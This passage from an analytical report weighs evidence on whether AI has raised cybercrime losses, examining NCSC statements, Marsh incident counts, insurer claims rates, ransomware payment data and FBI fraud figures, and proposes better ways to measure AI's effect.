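The two November statements probably describe different things, though they seem to conflict because a rise that began in September should have been visible by 3 November. The first compared exploitation with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The second, from the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses exploited faster*, was about attackers who use AI agents, however the agents get in. The post's examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs, which are setup mistakes that no patch would fix. The NCSC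 may also have learned of some September and October incidents only in November.

According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents, and the NCSC thought good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. He does not give the number of incidents or their cost. The rise fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

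AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and use AI agents in 5% of them. If they start using agents in 25%, AI-assisted attacks rise from 50 to 250, but the total stays at 1,000. Victims would lose more only if the agents succeeded more often, did more damage or left the criminals time for extra attacks.

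### Incidents at Marsh's clients

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI.

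Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If incidents were independent and the underlying rate hadn't changed, two counts of this size would typically differ by about 12. These differ by 57. But incidents often aren't independent, because one breach at a software supplier can lead dozens of its customers to report an incident in the same week. The October period also included the PHP emergency, when some companies may have reported a possible intrusion as a precaution.

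Two fortnights of data can't show a trend either. Comparing them with late October 2025 would remove any seasonal effect, and data from the months in between would show when the rise began.

Marsh may also have had more clients with cyber insurance in October than in May. Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch* (2026) reports that the number of cyber policies in force had grown by 35%. If Marsh's client list had grown that much from May to October, the same risk per client would have produced 65 incidents in October, and incidents per client would have risen by 62% instead of 119%. The list probably grew by less than 35% in those five months, so client growth is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

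The published figures don't include the number of clients, the cost of the incidents or how Marsh decided that AI was involved. Schnur also named slower containment of attacks as a main cause of the rise, although that would more obviously increase the cost of each incident than the number of incidents. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when companies worry about cyberattacks. The counts are still reasonable evidence that something changed between May and October, but they provide very little evidence about how much AI contributed or how much money was lost.

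### Claims in 2025

With insurers' claims data, we can better separate how often attacks happen from how much they cost. Insurers measure frequency in claims per policy, as in Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Multiplying that frequency by the average cost of a claim gives the claims cost per policy.

The insurer Coalition had more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries in 2025. Their claims rate rose 3% to 1.54%, while the average claim fell 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The 2024 figures below are calculated from those changes.

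| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policyholders | 1.50 | 1.54 | +3% |
| Average claim | About $143,000 | $116,000 | −19% |
| Claims cost per policyholder | About $2,140 | About $1,790 | −17% |

Claims became 3% more frequent but less severe over the year, and the cost per policyholder fell by about a sixth. The rise in frequency could easily be chance, since 100,000 policyholders would make only about 1,540 claims.

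The insurer Allianz Commercial reported a similar pattern in *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). The number of claims in the first half of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier, but severity fell by more than 50%, and claims above €1 million fell by around 30%. Both insurers credit better security at their customers. Coalition also sells security products, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but its figures don't support the simple sales pitch that attacks are getting more expensive.

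Insured companies aren't typical of all companies. Insurers may turn away companies with poor security, and large companies are more likely than small ones to be insured. The companies most exposed to an AI agent that looks for old weaknesses may therefore be the least represented in claims data.

By November 2026 Coalition was less reassuring. It warned that AI could increase claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). This is a projection, and Coalition sells insurance, so it gains if customers expect to need more. In September, premiums were falling, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. That isn't good evidence of low losses, because many insurers were competing for the same customers.

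### Ransomware payments

Chainalysis estimates that total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025 to about $820 million, while the median payment rose from about $12,700 to nearly $60,000 (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, 2026). The number of victims rose by half, and the share who paid dropped from 63% to 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026).

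Together these figures imply that about 31% fewer victims paid (1.5 × 29% ÷ 63% = 0.69) and that the average payment rose by about a third. The median payment rose far more, probably because many small payments disappeared. This calculation is rough because the victim count relies on gangs' own claims, which may include attacks that never happened.

The reported fall in total payments may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, but it now reports an 8% fall to $820 million in 2025, which implies a revised 2024 total of about $891 million. If the 2025 total grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $899 million, slightly above the revised 2024 total. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million.

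Losses can rise even when ransom payments fall, because victims who refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems. In SaferAI's scenario for small firms, recovery made up about 80% of the damage. With that split, if the number of victims rose by 50% and total ransom payments fell by 8%, total losses would still rise by about 38%. The security company Sophos (2026) found in its survey that the average cost of recovery had risen.

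Sophos also reports that the median ransom payment fell from $1 million to $769,000, whereas Chainalysis reports that it rose almost fivefold, to a much lower level. Sophos surveys organisations, while Chainalysis traces transactions, including small ones that a survey of established companies would probably miss.

Attack counts also differ between sources. Trendflows reports that ransomware complaints to the FBI rose from 3,156 to 3,611 in 2025, an increase of 14%, not 50%. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts victims named on the websites where gangs threaten to publish stolen files. It found a record 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, which is 12% lower but still more than twice the 977 from early 2024. Ransomware gangs had therefore greatly increased their attacks before Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April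 2026.

These records are a weak test of SaferAI's model, in which the AI of 2025 multiplies losses from ransomware attacks on small firms by about 2.4. Total ransom payments did not rise by anything close to that much. But the model assumes that every gang uses AI and that defenders don't respond, and neither was true in 2025.

### Fraud or exploited flaws?

Woods (2026) argues in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that AI affects different crimes at different speeds, and matters most at first where criminals can easily automate something they already do. The clearest case so far is business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into somebody's inbox and uses it for theft or fraud. The criminal has to write convincing messages, steal a password and search the inbox for something valuable. AI can do all of this without exploiting a software flaw.

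Woods, whom the Geneva Association (2026) lists as a Coalition contributor to one of its reports, writes that Coalition's overall claims rate was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. Email compromise claims, however, became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. This is compatible with a fairly stable overall rate because email compromise made up 31% of Coalition's incidents in 2025, according to Insurance Times. A 30% rise in those claims that lasted for only the final quarter would add about 2% to the whole year's claims.

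The increase began months before Mythos Preview, so that model's ability to exploit flaws or take over networks can't have started it. The AI phishing service that Woods mentions also appeared after the rise began, in February 2026. AI is still a plausible cause, because criminals already had models that could write and sort email. Coalition's data are much stronger evidence of the rise than of its cause.

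Woods also describes a fraud that Coalition handled in 2026. An employee joined a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the parent company's chief executive, who asked for help with a confidential acquisition. A fictitious law firm then supplied payment instructions, and the employee sent $190,000 to an account in Hong Kong. Patching software would not have prevented this loss, though calling a known number to verify the request might have.

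The FBI's list of the costliest crimes of 2025 also puts fraud far ahead. The ransomware figure here comes from its annual report.

| Type of crime | Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion |
| Data breach | $435 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

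Email compromise alone cost almost six times as much as the $518 million that the FBI attributes to its five cyber threats. But this comparison understates the cost of intrusions, because the FBI normally leaves out the downtime and repair work that make up most of it, whereas fraud victims can usually report the amount stolen. The FBI's figures also mostly miss the few enormous losses that intrusions cause, which differ from the many moderate losses caused by fraud. UnitedHealth lost $3.09 billion from the attack on Change Healthcare, about as much as all the email compromise losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025.

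Some thefts involve both fraud and hacking. The thieves who stole $6.3 billion from Binance used fake job interviews as well as malware, so the theft doesn't fit neatly into a table that lists fraud and hacking separately.

Nearly all of the growth in complaints and losses reported to the FBI since 2015 happened before AI agents could carry out an attack, so it would be risky to blame AI for any increase. Reported losses grew from about $1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International (2026). The 26% rise in 2025 was slower than the average of more than a third a year over the previous nine years. Complaints rose from 288,000 in 2015 to more than 1 million in 2025, and the average loss per complaint rose from about $3,500 to about $20,000.

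### Why AI's share is hard to measure

In 2025 the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of total reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that and email compromise for only $30.3 million, according to Security Point Break (2026).

This count depends on what victims noticed. Someone may realise afterwards that the face on a video call was fake. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's server, the company may not be able to tell that AI was involved, because the commands in its records could look much the same whether a person or a model typed them. The FBI's method will therefore detect AI more readily in fraud than in software exploitation. It could also overstate AI's role in fraud, for example if victims mention AI because a scammer advertised an AI trading program.

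The $30.3 million for email compromise looks especially low. A single deepfake call in 2024 cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. The $893.3 million total can't be compared with an earlier figure because the FBI didn't track the category in 2024, according to PPC Land. If the total doubles for 2026, part of the increase may come from victims and officials getting used to the new category.

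Insurers have a similar problem. In Allianz's annual ranking, businesses put AI second among their worries, but AI doesn't reach the top 20 in its claims data. Allianz explains that insurers file most AI losses under other labels, such as cyber, product liability or claims against a company's directors. It divides them into four types:

| Type of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in its blind spot |
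| AI-related | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about AI |
| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI for deepfakes or automated attacks |
| AI-dependency | A retailer can't manage its stock when the platform running its AI tools fails |

AI-accelerated losses are the only type that includes attacks in which AI exploits software flaws. Dependence on AI could make other attacks more expensive, because a company that has handed its forecasting and warehouse work to AI may have no one who remembers how to do it on paper.

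Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but an insurer can't know the size of losses it hasn't identified, and Allianz sells cover against many of them. Its finding is a good reason not to assume that few AI claims mean low AI losses, but it isn't evidence that the unidentified losses are large.

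Hinton also repeats a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups. If a hacking group starts using AI to polish its emails, attacks it would have made anyway might be counted in that category. Without knowing how many attackers adopted AI during the year, nobody can tell from the 89% how many extra attacks there were.

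Costs also arrive late, as they did after the attack on Change Healthcare. Claims from attacks in October 2026 will probably keep growing well into 2027, so an early total would understate the autumn's losses.

Other trends can be mistaken for an effect of AI, or can hide one. S&P Global cites geopolitical tension as a separate cause of more attacks and more pressure on insurers. Better security reduces losses. If AI raised losses by 20% while better defences cut them by 17%, the total would hardly change, and AI would appear to have had no effect.

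### What would show an effect?

The most useful record would follow the same companies over time and note when each attack happened, how the intruder got in and the final cost. It would count attacks by the date of the break-in, not the date of the report, and compare costs only at the same number of months after each attack. Insurers already hold much of this information. Coalition, for example, says its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders and covers both where AI has driven up claims and where it hasn't yet.

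A before-and-after comparison still wouldn't separate AI from everything else that changed. Comparing firms that patch slowly with firms that patch quickly would help, because cheaper exploitation of known flaws should hurt the slow ones more. In an invented example, an insurer has 50,000 of each and counts only claims that began with an exploited flaw:

| | Claims before | Claims after | Multiplied by |
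|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to patch | 300 | 600 | 2 |
| Quick to patch | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

If general causes such as geopolitical tension had affected both groups in the same proportion, the slow firms would have made 400 claims. Something else would have to explain the other 200, which would cost about $23 million at $116,000 each.

AI could be that explanation, but so could a single severe flaw in popular software. Claims spread over many unrelated flaws would be evidence for AI. So would investigators' reports of finding an AI agent's instructions or records on the attackers' servers, as long as they searched for them in every case and not only in those that looked unusual.

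The timing of open-weight model releases is another way to check whether AI is contributing to the rise. The rise reported by the NCSC began in September, around the time an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due. That timing is weak evidence, particularly because the tool used against the European Commission had come out in July. A second rise soon after the release of an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, mainly among firms that earlier open models couldn't reach, would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

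Counts of exploited flaws would also help if they gave the date of the first attack and the number of victims. Without those details, a rise in the count could mean that attackers had spread the same number of attacks over more flaws. Verizon's yearly data on how attackers get in will be slow to show a change. If the next edition covers the twelve months to October 2026, only the last two months will fall within the rise that the NCSC described, so even a large change since September would barely change the yearly figure.

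An AI effect on losses would look less likely if AI-assisted attacks kept multiplying through 2027 while, among companies that are slow to install patches, the number of successful intrusions per company and the final cost of those intrusions stayed level. Criminals would then mostly be using AI to do the same work with less effort.
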